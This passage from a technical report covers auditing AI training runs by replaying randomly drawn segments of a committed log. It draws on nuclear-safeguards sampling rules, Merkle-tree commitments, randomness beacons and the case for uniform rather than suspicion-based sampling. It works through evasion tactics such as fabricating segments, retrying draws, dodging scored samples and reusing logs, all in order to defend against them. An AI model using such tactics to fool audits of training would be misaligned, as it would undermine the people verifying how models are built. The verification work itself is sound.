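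The sensitivity of a replay in this design depends on how many weights the trainer has altered. According to the security proof, the system replays a selected update and then compares one randomly chosen weight. If the trainer has altered only a thousandth of the weights, the comparison has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a difference. Fingerprints of the weights help because a change must affect more than a minimum number of weights to leave a fingerprint intact. That minimum can still be a tiny share of a large model, so the guaranteed sensitivity is low for carefully hidden changes. It is much higher for ordinary training on undeclared data, which changes most of the weights.

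### Testing the formula on fabricated runs

Nguyen and colleagues compared the basic formula with the results of 405 fabricated runs. They used three kinds of small neural network, which classified particle-physics data, distinguished cats from dogs in photographs, and reconstructed images of handwritten digits. A simulated forger trained each model honestly for the first 90%, 70% or 50% of the steps and then stopped. It submitted its last genuine checkpoint as both the start and the end of every remaining segment.

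The inspector drew ten different segments of 50 steps from each run. Any segment that the forger had skipped entirely gave an error of exactly 1, and the tolerance was never above 0.84, so q was 100% for those segments. The formula therefore predicts that at most (1 − f)¹⁰ of the runs would pass.

| f | Predicted pass rate | Measured pass rate across the three networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | at most 35% | 31–49% |
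| 30% | at most 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | at most 0.1% | 0% |

Each measured rate comes from 45 runs of one network. At f = 30%, the prediction was about one pass in 45 runs, and one or two runs passed. At f = 50%, 45 runs were too few to test the figure of 0.1%, since even a true rate of 2% would often produce no passes.

The photograph classifier had the highest rate, 49%, at f = 10%, where 22 of the 45 fabricated runs passed. Nguyen and colleagues traced each pass and found that in 21 of them, none of the ten draws had landed on a fabricated segment. The classifier's runs had only 83 segments each, of which the forger had skipped eight entirely and one in part. The exact formula gives a 30% chance of missing all nine, so about 13 runs should have passed this way.

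With 45 independent sets of draws, luck would produce 21 or more escapes about 1% of the time, and an excess this large in at least one of the three networks about 3% of the time. Luck is still the most likely explanation, because the forger always skipped the end of the run, regardless of the draws. A larger experiment could settle this with little compute, since it could repeat the draws without repeating the training.

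The basic formula doesn't cover the remaining pass. In that run, the inspector drew the one fabricated segment that the forger had partly computed. The forger had stopped after 35 of its 50 steps, so the error was 0.58 instead of 1. The tolerance for that run was 0.65, so the segment passed. The formula with q would cover this case only if the inspector knew that partly fabricated segments have a lower sensitivity than skipped ones.

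### Conditions for using the formula

The formula holds only if the trainer cannot predict which segments will be replayed, an assumption that Su and colleagues state explicitly. In the experiment above, the software chose the segments when each run began. This did not affect the results because the simulated forger ignored the choice, but a real trainer would not ignore it.

The log must also stay fixed after the inspector draws the sample. Otherwise, a trainer who had fabricated 20 segments could wait for the sample and repair only the fabricated segments in it. In the example run, a sample of 277 contains fewer than three of the 20 on average, so the trainer would keep most of the compute it had saved.

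The segments should also take equal amounts of compute, because the formula uses the number of segments, while a rule on hidden training is based on the number of operations. Suppose the last 100 segments of the example run process longer texts and take five times as much compute as the others. The whole run then takes as much compute as 2,400 ordinary segments, and 1% of that is 24 ordinary segments. If the trainer saves this compute by fabricating 24 ordinary segments, an inspector can catch it with 234 replays at P = 95%. But the trainer can save slightly more by fabricating only five of the longer segments, and the inspector then needs 901 replays for the same probability.

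The inspector can avoid this by requiring the trainer to place checkpoints at equal intervals of compute, or by drawing segments with probability proportional to their compute. Either way, the probability that a draw hits fabricated work equals the fabricated share of the compute, so the basic formula applies again and gives 299 draws for a share of 1%.

Finally, the inspector has to draw segments one at a time, not in blocks. It might be tempting to load one checkpoint and replay ten segments in a row, but a trainer who skips part of a run will often skip neighbouring segments, as the forger did in the experiment. Ten neighbours then provide little more information than one. Stevenson describes the same problem with animals from one herd, which tend to be alike, and corrects for it by multiplying the sample size by

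1 + (b − 1)ρ

where b is the number of animals from each herd and ρ measures how similar they are, from 0 for no more alike than strangers to 1 for identical. For blocks of ten segments that are either all honest or all fabricated, ρ = 1 and the multiplier is 10. Catching f = 10% with 95% probability would then take 29 blocks, or 290 replayed segments. If the inspector draws segments singly, it doesn't matter whether the trainer has clustered the fabricated ones or scattered them, and 29 replays are enough.

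## What nuclear inspectors' sampling rules offer

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used random sampling for decades to check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors cannot measure every drum of uranium in a fuel factory, so they measure a random sample and compare the results with the operator's records. Auditors of training runs can borrow the inspectors' sample-size formula, which also works for short runs and rare fabrication, and their method of combining many crude checks with a few precise ones. But the nuclear rules start from an agreed amount of material that matters, and training has no equivalent.

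### What the inspectors look for

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20%. These figures allow for losses during processing. An inspection should show whether anyone has diverted one significant quantity or more since the last stocktaking.

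Inspectors sort the items in a facility into strata, which are groups of physically and chemically similar items, such as drums of the same powder. They draw a sample from each stratum and, in attribute sampling, judge each sampled item sound or defective.

In *Attributes Sampling*, Avenhaus and Canty (1996) contrast attribute sampling with variables sampling, which takes measurement errors into account and can therefore raise false alarms. Attribute sampling assumes that defects are too obvious for false alarms to occur. Replay falls between the two, because the inspector measures the distance between checkpoints but then passes or fails the segment by checking that distance against a tolerance. An audit that uses the attribute-sampling formula therefore needs a separate allowance for false rejections.

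The IAEA divides the detection probability into the selection probability, which is the chance of drawing a defective item, and the identification probability, which is the chance of recognising that it is defective. The identification probability corresponds to the sensitivity q of a replay.

### The sample-size formula

Inspectors plan for the diverter's best strategy. In its *Safeguards Technical Manual*, the IAEA (1982) reasons that a diverter will falsify as few items as possible, and will therefore empty each one completely. If the goal is to detect the loss of an amount M, and each item holds an amount x, the diverter must falsify d = M/x items, rounded up. For a stratum of N items and an accepted miss probability b, the sample size is

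n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

rounded up. This is the earlier calculation for selecting each segment independently, with p = n/N and perfect sensitivity, solved for n.

Suppose a store holds 300 containers of low-enriched uranium, each with 5 kg of uranium-235. The goal is to detect the loss of 75 kg with 90% probability. The diverter must empty 15 containers, so

n = 300 × (1 − 0.1^(1/15)) = 42.7

and the inspectors sample 43.

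The IAEA often accepts a detection probability below 90%. Its glossary lists three common levels for planning a sample: low (20%), medium (50%) and high (90%). Reaching them would require checking 5, 14 and 43 containers in the store, or replaying 23, 69 and 218 segments in the example training run with 20 fabricated segments. A low level can make sense for inspectors who have other safeguards, such as seals and cameras, but it is harder to justify in an audit that relies on replay alone.

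The formula slightly overestimates the sample. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, found that the exact calculation saves at most three samples in any case relevant to nuclear safeguards. A more accurate approximation in the 1982 manual helps to explain why:

n = ½(1 − b^(1/d))(2N − d + 1)

The simple formula exceeds this by ½(d − 1)(1 − b^(1/d)). Before rounding, the excess is always less than half of −ln b, which is about 1.5 items for 95% detection and 2.3 for 99%.

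The IAEA's formula works equally well for training runs. For 200, 20, 2 and 1 fabricated segments in the example run, it gives 30, 279, 1,553 and 1,900 replays at P = 95%. None is more than two above the exact number. The basic formula becomes inaccurate when fabrication is very rare, so an inspector who wants one formula for every case should use the IAEA's.

### Why spreading the diversion does not help

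The 1982 manual shows that taking a little from each of several strata does not improve a diverter's overall chance of escaping detection, provided the inspectors use the same M and b for every stratum. Taking a share s of the goal amount from one stratum leaves a miss probability of about bˢ there, so the inspectors would probably miss any one small loss. But the shares add up to 1, so multiplying these probabilities shows that the chance of missing every loss is still about b.

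The manual's example is a fuel factory with seven strata, where inspectors aim to detect the loss of 1,500 kg of uranium and accept a 5% chance of missing it. In one scenario, the diverter takes 600 kg from each of the two largest strata and the remaining 300 kg from three others. The chance of missing the loss is 30% in each of the large strata and between 74% and 85% in the other three, but the chance of missing it in all five is 4.4%. Two other ways of dividing the 1,500 kg give 4.9% and 4.3%. The manual also treats the problem as a game between diverter and inspector and arrives at nearly the same sample sizes.

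*Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification* (Sanborn, 1981) describes a method for reducing some of the samples that need precise instruments, while the detection probability still depends only on the total amount falsified.

The argument assumes that all items in a stratum hold the same amount, which is rarely quite true, as Jaech and Donoho (1989) point out in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*. Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017), in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*, model a diverter who collects a significant quantity from as few items as possible by emptying the fullest ones. If half of the 300 containers held 6 kg and half held 4 kg, the average would still be 5 kg, but the diverter could collect a significant quantity from 13 of the fuller containers. The sample of 43 would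 then detect the loss with 87% probability instead of 90%.

### Many crude measurements and a few precise ones

The diverter could take half the material from each of 30 containers instead of emptying 15. More containers are then defective, so a sample of 23 has a 90% chance of including at least one. But the inspectors need an instrument that can distinguish a half-full container from a full one. The table extends the calculation to smaller thefts from each container.

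| Share taken from each container | Containers falsified | Sample size for P = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15 | 43 |
| Half | 30 | 23 |
| A fifth | 75 | 10 |
| A twentieth | 300 | 3 |

The last row is the limit, because the diverter has run out of containers.

The IAEA distinguishes three kinds of defect, each of which calls for a different measurement. In a gross defect, all or most of the material is missing. The 1982 manual suggests that tipping a container might reveal that more than half of its contents are gone. In a partial defect, some fraction of the material remains. Inspectors can check for this by measuring the radiation from a closed container, with an uncertainty of 1–10% according to NEI Magazine, a nuclear industry publication. In a bias defect, only a small fraction is missing, and detecting it requires laboratory analysis of a small amount of the material, with an uncertainty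 of 0.1–1%.

The manual assumes that an instrument reliably exposes a defect of more than four times its standard error. A radiation detector with a standard error of 5% would therefore catch the loss of more than a fifth of a container's contents. In the example store, the inspectors could tip 20 containers, measure 13 with the detector and send material from 10 to the laboratory. Any of these 43 measurements would expose an empty container. The 23 detector and laboratory measurements would also expose a half-empty one, and the 10 laboratory measurements would expose losses too small for the detector.

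An instrument's chance of recognising a defect rises gradually with the size of the defect. Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, therefore look for the defect size for which the more precise instrument must measure the most items. They use that instrument on that many items and the cruder one on the rest of the sample. Sanborn, in *Multi-Level Attributes Sampling Schemes for Material Accountancy Verification*, shows how to combine any number of instruments and still guarantee a chosen detection probability.

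This guarantee depends on a sufficiently precise instrument. Reardon, Mullen and Harms (1981), in *Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation*, modelled factories that make low-enriched uranium fuel, with a goal of detecting the loss of 75 kg of uranium-235 with 95% probability. Inspectors with enough resources could meet the goal for gross defects. They could also detect smaller losses that occurred before workers loaded the fuel pellets into rods, though perhaps with less than 95% probability. Taking more samples would not let them detect smaller losses that occurred after loading, for which they would probably need additional measures such as surveillance.

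### Applying the rules to a training log

Most of the nuclear terms have a counterpart in an audit of a training run. The figures are for the example run, again assuming it uses 10²⁷ operations.

| Nuclear inspection | Audit of a training run |
|---|---|
| Item | Segment |
| Amount of material in an item | Compute per segment (5 × 10²³ operations) |
| Significant quantity | Least useful fabrication (for example, 10²⁵ operations) |
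| Number of items to falsify, d | Number of segments to fabricate, D (20) |
| Stratum | Training phase whose segments take similar compute |
| Gross defect | Skipped segment |
| Partial defect | Partly fabricated segment |
| Bias defect | Small shortcut within a segment |

Strata are useful when segments take unequal amounts of compute. In the earlier case, where the last 100 segments each take five times as much compute as the others, a single random sample needed 901 replays to have a 95% chance of catching fabrication worth 1% of the run.

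Treating the two phases as separate strata reduces this number to 270. In the first phase, 1% of the run's compute equals 24 segments, so D is 24 and the formula gives 223 replays. In the second, D is 24/5 = 4.8, which gives 47. Leaving D unrounded protects against fabrication that mixes long and ordinary segments. The 270 replays use as much compute as 458 ordinary segments, or 19% of the run, compared with about 45% for the single sample. The inspector has at least a 95% chance of drawing some of the fabrication, however the trainer divides it between the phases.

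Each phase can also have its own tolerance, which is useful if honest replays drift further in some phases than in others. The inspector should define the phases by compute per segment and numerical behaviour, even if the trainer's names for them suggest a different division.

A trainer might try to avoid detection through partial defects, fabricating half the work in each of 40 segments instead of all the work in 20. If every replay of a half-fabricated segment exposed it, 145 replays would be enough for 95% detection. The inspector is already replaying 279 segments to catch skipped ones, which is enough if the comparison detects at least 52% of the half-fabricated segments replayed. If the trainer spread the same amount of fabrication over more segments, faking a tenth of the work in each, a sensitivity of 11% would be enough. As a rule of thumb, the sensitivity must be slightly higher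 than the fabricated share of each segment. Like the formula with q, this rule fails if one trick stays within the tolerance every time.

If the usual comparison is not sensitive enough, the inspector can compare some segments more precisely. For example, 145 of the 279 replays could run on the same kind of chip as the original training, where smaller numerical differences may permit a stricter tolerance. Choi and colleagues' cruder checks, on the movement of the weights and on memorisation, take little compute, so an inspector can apply them to every segment. Detection then depends only on how sensitive the checks are, not on which segments are sampled.

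### An earlier application to chips

In 2023, Shavit applied similar arithmetic to inspecting AI chips for stored fingerprints of a model's weights. A chip used in a forbidden training run corresponds to a defective item, and the number of such chips depends on the size of the run.

Shavit estimated the work needed to detect a training run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world, with 90% probability, within 30 days of its end. The estimate assumed 10 million chips, more than five times the global stock in 2022, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100. Inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 active at the IAEA in 2021.

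These figures are now mainly of historical interest. For a run of fixed size, the number of samples rises in proportion to both the number of chips and their speed, because a run on faster chips needs a smaller share of the world's stock. The estimate also covers only chip inspections. Checking the training logs used to explain the fingerprints would take further work.

### Where the comparison fails

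Training has no agreed significant quantity. The nuclear figures are based on the amount of material needed for a bomb, and they change slowly. Reardon and colleagues used 75 kg for low-enriched uranium in 1981, and the IAEA still listed that figure in 2022. Shavit noted in 2023 that developers could not reliably predict a model's capabilities from its training compute, and left the choice of thresholds to future research. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so any compute threshold would need regular revision. Such a threshold would hardly help with aims such as inserting a backdoor.

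Nuclear inspectors also have more time. The IAEA estimates that turning low-enriched uranium into metal parts for a weapon takes three to twelve months, so inspectors who discover a loss soon afterwards may still have time to act before anyone has a bomb. But a hidden training run produces a usable model as soon as it ends, so an audit that begins after the declared run has finished may expose the violation too late to prevent it.

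The largest difference is that nuclear material does not disappear. Inspectors can add the opening stock and receipts, subtract the shipments and closing stock, and see whether anything is missing. In an example from the 1982 manual, a plant starts with 1,000 units, receives 500 and ships 800, so it should have 700 left. Someone removes 100, leaving 600. If the operator records 600 as the closing stock, the accounts show a shortfall of 100. If the operator records 700, the accounts balance, but measurements of the stock reveal 100 units fewer than recorded. If the operator records a figure in between, both discrepancies appear, and with perfect measurements they add up to 100.

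Inspectors can't draw up such a balance from a training log, because data and weights can be copied without anything going missing, and past computation leaves no material to weigh. The closest substitute is chip time. An inspector could compare how much computation a trainer's chips were able to do with how much the trainer declared.

That comparison would have to be very accurate. The IAEA usually treats an imbalance as significant if it exceeds two or three standard errors. An inspector would need to know the chips' real output with a standard error of 0.3–0.5% to notice 10²⁵ operations missing from a total of 10²⁷. Even with accounts that accurate, nuclear inspectors can miss a significant quantity in a large plant. In Reardon and colleagues' model of a factory that processes 600 tonnes of uranium a year, the standard error was 0.3% of that amount, or about 1,780 kg. A significant quantity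 was 2,500 kg of the factory's uranium, which is only 1.4 standard errors.

The IAEA warns that an operator may borrow material from another facility to fill a gap during an inspection. The same trick is easier with training logs because they can be copied. A trainer could submit one genuine log as the record of two separate runs, and every segment would replay correctly both times. Requiring fresh random starting weights for each run would prevent this.

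Inspectors can put a physical seal on a store of uranium to reveal tampering. A training log needs an equivalent that is in place before the inspector draws the sample.

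## Fixing the log before the segments are drawn

The sample sizes calculated so far are valid only if the trainer cannot predict the draw and cannot change the log afterwards. Otherwise, the audit may detect nothing. If the trainer of the example run learns in advance which 277 segments the inspector will replay, it can compute those segments honestly, each from an invented starting checkpoint, and make up the rest of the log. Every replay will then match, although the trainer has done only 13.9% of the declared work. Both conditions therefore require the trainer to commit to the complete log before anyone generates the randomness that selects the segments.

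### Hashes and Merkle trees

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single bit gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. A trainer that has handed over the hash of a checkpoint therefore cannot substitute a different checkpoint without the inspector noticing.

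A Merkle tree combines many hashes into one. Take a log with four checkpoints, C₀ to C₃, and write H(a, b) for the hash of a followed by b. The trainer first hashes each checkpoint together with its position:

h₀ = H(0, C₀), h₁ = H(1, C₁), h₂ = H(2, C₂), h₃ = H(3, C₃)

It then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left, the root:

h₀₁ = H(h₀, h₁), h₂₃ = H(h₂, h₃), root = H(h₀₁, h₂₃)

The trainer hands over only the root. If the inspector later asks for C₂, the trainer supplies an opening, which consists of C₂, h₃ and h₀₁. The inspector computes h₂ from C₂, combines it with h₃ to get h₂₃, combines h₀₁ with h₂₃, and compares the result with the root. Any change to C₂ would produce a different root. The other three checkpoints stay private, and the position numbers prevent the trainer from passing off C₂ as C₃.

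Doubling the number of checkpoints adds only one hash to each opening. The example run has 2,001 checkpoints, so an opening contains 11 hashes, or 352 bytes, alongside the 10 TB checkpoint.

A plain hash lets someone confirm a guess about a file's contents. Billions of weights are infeasible to guess, so the risk is to records with few plausible values, such as the learning rate. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a system for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, therefore adds a random 256-bit number, called a salt, to each record before hashing it.

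### What the commitment has to cover

After seeing the draw, the trainer can still choose anything it left out of the commitment. *VRMaaS* (2026), which deals with proofs about models that score other models' answers, warns of the same weakness in cryptographic proofs. Each omission from a training log lets the trainer cheat in a different way.

| Left out of the commitment | What the trainer can do after the draw |
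|---|---|
| Weights at each boundary | Compute the drawn segments honestly and replace the invented ones |
| Optimizer state | Invent running averages that push the replay towards the logged end |
| Data and its order | Pick batches whose gradients lead from the logged start to the logged end |
| Random seeds | Try many seeds and submit the one whose replay comes closest |
| Code version and settings | Claim a learning rate of zero for a skipped segment, so that the weights should not have moved |
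| Final model | Deliver a model that did not come from the logged run |

Xia and colleagues include the weights, both of Adam's averages, the state of the random-number generator, the step counters, and the positions in the learning-rate schedule and the data. Nguyen and colleagues save the optimizer state at the start of each segment but save only the weights at the end, so they cannot tell from replay whether the trainer altered the optimizer state between two segments. Su and colleagues commit to the optimizer state at every boundary, but leave attacks aimed directly at it out of scope. Liu and Sharma fix the code by hashing the compiled program that carries out a training step.

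The rules of the audit should also be fixed in advance to protect the trainer. Otherwise, an inspector who dislikes the log could tighten the rules after seeing it. Su and colleagues publish the tolerance before training starts. Xia and colleagues register the sampling rule, the sample size and the source of randomness.

### The full sequence in one system

Su and colleagues put these steps in order for a customer who outsources fine-tuning. The customer first posts the task on a blockchain, a public ledger whose past entries nobody can practically alter. The initial model and the dataset are too large to post, so the customer posts their Merkle roots.

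The provider then trains the model and keeps the state at every segment boundary. When it has finished, it posts one root for the delivered model and another for the ordered list of saved states. The protocol now takes a random value that did not exist before, such as the hash of a later block, and computes

seed = H("audit", model root, state root, later value)

A public rule turns this seed into a list of segments, so everyone gets the same list. Because the seed depends on the two roots, a provider who substitutes a different log gets a different list.

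Suppose the draw includes the segment from step 73,000 to step 73,100 of the example run. The provider opens checkpoints 730 and 731, counting from zero. The auditors check that both match the state root at those positions and that the batches match the dataset root. They also check the run's first and last states against the declared initial model and the delivered model. Then they replay the segment.

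### Where the randomness can come from

The possible sources of the later value differ in who might learn or influence the draw too early, and in whether outsiders can check the draw.

| Source | Who could cheat | Can outsiders check the draw? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector's secret choice | The inspector | Only with extra evidence |
| Public beacon | The beacon's operator | Yes |
| Block hash | Whoever produces the block | Yes |
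| Joint coin toss | Neither side alone, but one side can walk away | Yes, if both sides sign their messages |
| The commitment alone | The trainer | Yes, but the draw is worthless |

The simplest option is for the inspector to choose the segments privately after receiving the commitment. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes this for agreements between rival states. The inspector holds only hashes and can ask about a random subset of them for as long as the other side stores the underlying data. But outsiders cannot tell whether the choice was random. A bribed inspector could warn the trainer, and a hostile one could pick the segments with the most valuable secrets.

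A public beacon publishes random numbers on a fixed schedule. NIST, the US standards institute, runs a prototype that issues 512 random bits every 60 seconds. Each value carries a sequence number, a time stamp, a signature and the hash of the previous value, so even NIST cannot alter an old value unnoticed. But NIST could still know a value before publishing it.

Combining several beacons reduces this risk. In NIST's draft standard of May 2019, which Blackwell's paper summarises, each value comes with a commitment to the randomness in the next one. An operator therefore cannot adjust its next value after seeing what other beacons publish. The operator also already holds that next value, so an audit should use a later one.

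Other beacons require less trust in a single operator. Xia and colleagues specify drand, which several organisations run jointly, so nobody learns a value early unless enough of them collude. Help Net Security's *CURBy* describes a beacon that derives its bits from measurements on photons and lets anyone trace each step of the process.

A block hash needs no separate beacon, but whoever produces the block may be able to discard it and try again. If the sample has a 95% chance of catching the fraud, a trainer that can discard one unfavourable block raises its chance of escape from 5% to almost 10%.

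If the trainer and the inspector don't trust an outside operator to draw the segments, they can generate the random draw together. After the trainer has committed to the log, the inspector picks a secret random number and sends the trainer its hash. The trainer replies with a random number of its own. The inspector then reveals the secret number, the trainer checks it against the hash, and the two numbers together determine which segments are drawn. Neither side can steer the result, but the inspector sees it first and could abandon the audit if it dislikes the draw, so the parties must agree beforehand on what happens in that case.

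### Draws that the trainer can retry

If the draw is derived from the commitment alone, it needs no outside randomness, but the trainer can compute it before handing anything over. The trainer can fabricate 20 segments, compute the root and check whether any of the 20 would be drawn. If so, it can change one salt and try again. When the detection probability is 95%, one draw in 20 misses all the fabricated segments, so the trainer needs about 20 attempts on average.

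Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, measured this attack in a system that checks how a language model computed its answers. With GPT-2, one attempt took 12.5 milliseconds, so 20 attempts would take a quarter of a second. An attempt can be faster with a Merkle tree, because changing the salt of one small record requires only about a dozen new hashes.

Drawing more segments is a poor remedy, because the inspector would have to replay roughly 1,870 of the 2,000 to make the trainer need about 10²⁴ attempts.

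Outside randomness solves the problem only if the trainer gets just one draw. Lim and Yong warn that a dishonest trainer could register many commitments before a beacon value appears, then submit the one with the most favorable draw. The trainer could also choose among past beacon values or start again under a new session number. The inspector should therefore accept only one commitment per run, and the parties should agree in advance which beacon value to use. Liu and Sharma apply a similar rule, which counts an aborted run as a failed one.

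Liu and Sharma compute their draws from the commitments, but they add a secret key meant to be hidden from the trainer. A protected program on the trainer's own machine holds the key and replaces it after each record. This works only if the trainer cannot extract the key or alter the program. Their practical version relies on obfuscated code for this protection, and they treat its security as an engineering assumption. That assumption may be reasonable for a public leaderboard of research models, but a state with skilled hackers would be much harder to defend against.

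### When to draw

It is safest to draw the segments after the trainer has committed to the whole run, but the trainer must then store every checkpoint until that point. Nguyen and colleagues reduce the storage by committing and drawing after each pass through the training data, so the trainer can delete the segments that were not selected. The drawback is that with a fixed number of draws, the trainer can tell when checking is over.

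How much the trainer gains depends on the sample size. When n draws fall at random among N segments, the average number of segments after the last draw is

(N − n) / (n + 1)

In the example run, that is 181 segments for ten draws, 66 for 29 draws and 6 for 277 draws. With ten draws, the trainer could fabricate about 9% of the run at no risk, or slightly less if it learns of the draws only at the end of each stage. It could also start fabricating earlier, when few draws remain, and accept a small risk.

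Selecting each segment independently removes this advantage. For each segment, the inspector hashes the random value together with the segment's number, converts the result to a fraction between 0 and 1, and replays the segment if the fraction is below the chosen rate. Each stage needs a new random value, published after that stage's commitment, because a single value for the whole run would reveal which later segments will be replayed.

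Committing in stages also forces a trainer to settle the early history before the model is finished. A trainer who commits only at the end can study the finished model and invent a history that leads to it. Staged commitments don't help if the trainer finished the real model before the declared run began.

The parties also need proof that the commitment came before the randomness. Lim and Yong note that a beacon's time stamp shows only when the beacon published its value. In Xia and colleagues' design, the auditor confirms receipt of the commitment, and the first drand value after that determines the draw. Their prototype, however, generates its randomness locally. Lim and Yong leave the registration service to whoever deploys their system. The hashing is standard, but an inspector would have to build and test much of the procedure around it.

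### Showing that the segments form one run

Replay tests segments one at a time, so the inspector also has to confirm that each segment starts from exactly the state where the previous one ended. Su and colleagues' single list of shared states, described earlier, guarantees that these two states match.

If the trainer commits to each segment's start and end separately, the inspector can check that the hash of each segment's end matches the hash of the next segment's start. In the example run, this means comparing 1,999 pairs of short strings, one for each internal boundary. The hashes must match exactly, because an honest trainer continues from the state it saved and rounding can't explain a difference. Nguyen and colleagues' protocol lacks this check. They note that a scientist could therefore commit to segments from one run and submit the model from another, and that comparing the committed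 hashes would prevent this.

Sharing states between segments also makes some fabrication easier to catch. Lim and Yong observe that one false state between two otherwise honest stretches of computation makes both wrong. If a trainer replaces only checkpoint 730, the segments on either side will both fail a replay, so D is 2 instead of 1. For only one segment to fail, the trainer has to continue training honestly from the false checkpoint.

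The first state in the chain must match the declared starting model, and the last must match the delivered model. In fine-tuning, the provider often trains only some of the weights, so Su and colleagues also check that the others have not changed. A continuous chain with the correct first and last states can still contain a false segment that joins two real runs.

### Deriving the starting weights and data order from the dataset

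When training starts from random weights, the trainer could choose supposedly random weights that lie close to the model it wants to explain. Choi and colleagues note that statistical tests of randomness are too loose to rule this out. The trainer could also work backwards, inventing or reordering training examples so that each step moves the weights in a convenient direction.

Choi and colleagues block both tricks by computing the random seed from the dataset itself:

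s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, and r is a 32-bit number that the trainer may choose, to allow repeating an experiment with different seeds. One public procedure turns s into the starting weights, and another turns s into the order of the examples. The inspector can recompute the weights and the order from the hashes of the examples.

To design an example that pushes the weights in a particular direction, a forger has to know what the weights will be when the model trains on that example. But altering the example changes s, which changes the starting weights and reshuffles the whole dataset, so the forger's calculation no longer applies.

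The trainer can still try many values of r and keep the order it likes best, but this gives it little control. In a run with 2,000 segments, putting one particular example into a chosen segment takes about 2,000 attempts. Putting three examples into chosen segments takes about 8 billion, almost twice the number of possible values of r. The trainer can get more attempts by making small changes to the data, but each additional example multiplies the number of attempts needed by 2,000.

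Choi and colleagues also argue informally that a forger cannot find a valid seed that leads to a chosen final model. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's behaviour unchanged. A layer of 1,000 units therefore has 1,000! equivalent arrangements, a number with 2,568 digits, and training from random weights is equally likely to end at any of them. If the arrangements lie far apart, a forger has almost no chance of reaching a particular one by trying seeds. The argument fails for simple linear models, which end up near the same weights from any start, and Choi and colleagues leave open which conditions a neural network must meet for it to hold.

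The method requires the trainer to have the data before training begins. If data arrives in large batches, the trainer can compute a new seed for each batch. Choi and colleagues' protocol does not cover reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own actions, because nobody knows the data in advance.

### What a commitment cannot prove

A commitment shows that a record has not changed since a certain time, but the record may have been false from the start. A trainer can commit to 2,001 files of random numbers, and the root will look like any other. Xia and colleagues stress that a valid hash proves neither that a computation took place nor what happened before a checkpoint. The losses and other measurements that a trainer reports during the run don't prove these things either. The inspector can tell whether the contents are genuine only by opening and replaying segments,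 and a trainer may refuse to open them.

A commitment also doesn't show that the trainer ran nothing else, since a second model could be trained on other chips and never logged. Cankaya's proposal addresses this by recording activity whether or not the owner declares it. Simple devices on a data centre's network cables would hash all traffic entering and leaving its AI servers, and the owner would have to explain any part of that traffic on request. A hidden training run would then leave hashes that the declared work couldn't explain. The proposal is a working draft, and it depends on guards, cameras and inspections to ensure that the servers have no other outside connection.

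## Choosing segments at random or by suspicion

Once the log is fixed and the draw is unpredictable, the inspector must decide whether to give every segment the same chance of selection. The sample sizes for the example run are based on equal chances. The inspector could instead score each segment for signs of fabrication, such as an unusually large change in the weights, and replay those with the highest scores. Scoring can greatly reduce the number of replays needed when cheating leaves traces, but a trainer who knows the scoring rule can fabricate segments that score low.

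### What a good score saves

Suppose the trainer has fabricated 20 of the 2,000 segments, and a score places 12 of them among the 300 most suspicious. If the inspector draws at random from only those 300, 66 replays have a 95% chance of including a fabricated segment. Uniform draws from the whole run would need 277 replays for the same chance. But if the score places only one of the 20 in the top 300, 66 replays from that group have a 22% chance of including it. With 66 uniform draws from the whole run, the chance of including a fabricated segment would be 49%.

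For each kind of tampering, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters in three runs of 200 steps and altered five steps in each run. For every step, the trainer reports how much the loss changed since the previous step and how far the weights moved. The researchers gave a step a higher score the further these figures lay from the run's median. A random ordering would have put about two of the 15 altered steps in the top 15% of scores. Nine were there when the tampering quadrupled the learning rate, but only one was when it skipped the weight update.

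The inspector in these tests took 80% of its draws from the top 15% and the rest from all remaining steps. It needed 19 draws to have a 90% chance of selecting a step altered by the changed learning rate, compared with 74 draws under uniform sampling. For the same chance of selecting a skipped update, it needed 33 draws in one run and 92 in the other two.

Xia and colleagues also timed complete audits of a smaller model. Scoring cut the time by 49% for five changes to the learning rate and by 67% for ten, but raised it by 38% for five skipped updates. They set the number of draws knowing which steps they had altered. A real inspector wouldn't know this, so they couldn't tell in advance whether scoring would save time.

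### Why equal chances give the best guarantee

A cautious inspector judges a selection rule by its worst case, in which the trainer knows the rule and fabricates the segments least likely to be replayed. The minimax rule is the one with the best worst case. If all segments are worth the same to the trainer, the minimax rule is uniform sampling.

This is easiest to see when the trainer fabricates only one segment. With 277 replays, the selection probabilities of the 2,000 segments add up to 277, so their average is 13.85%. If one segment's probability is above the average, another's must be below it, and the trainer will fabricate that segment. The inspector can guarantee a 13.85% chance of replaying the fabricated segment only by making all the probabilities equal.

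A trainer who fabricates 20 segments chosen at random has about a 5% chance of escaping detection whichever 277 segments the inspector replays, because 20 random segments are equally likely to avoid any given set of 277. No selection rule can therefore guarantee more than about a 95% chance of detection. Uniform sampling reaches this limit because it gives every possible set of 20 fabricated segments the same chance of detection. For this to hold, every possible sample of 277 must be equally likely. Giving each segment an equal chance of selection isn't enough, since drawing segments in blocks also does that.

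Suppose the inspector uses half of its 277 replays on scored segments, leaving 138 uniform draws. If the trainer can keep its 20 fabricated segments out of the scored group, the detection probability falls from 95% to about 76%, although the audit takes as much compute as before. The table shows other ways to divide the 277 replays, with the uniform draws taken from the whole run.

| Uniform replays | Scored replays | Detection probability if the trainer avoids the scored segments |
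|---|---|---|
| 277 | 0 | 95% |
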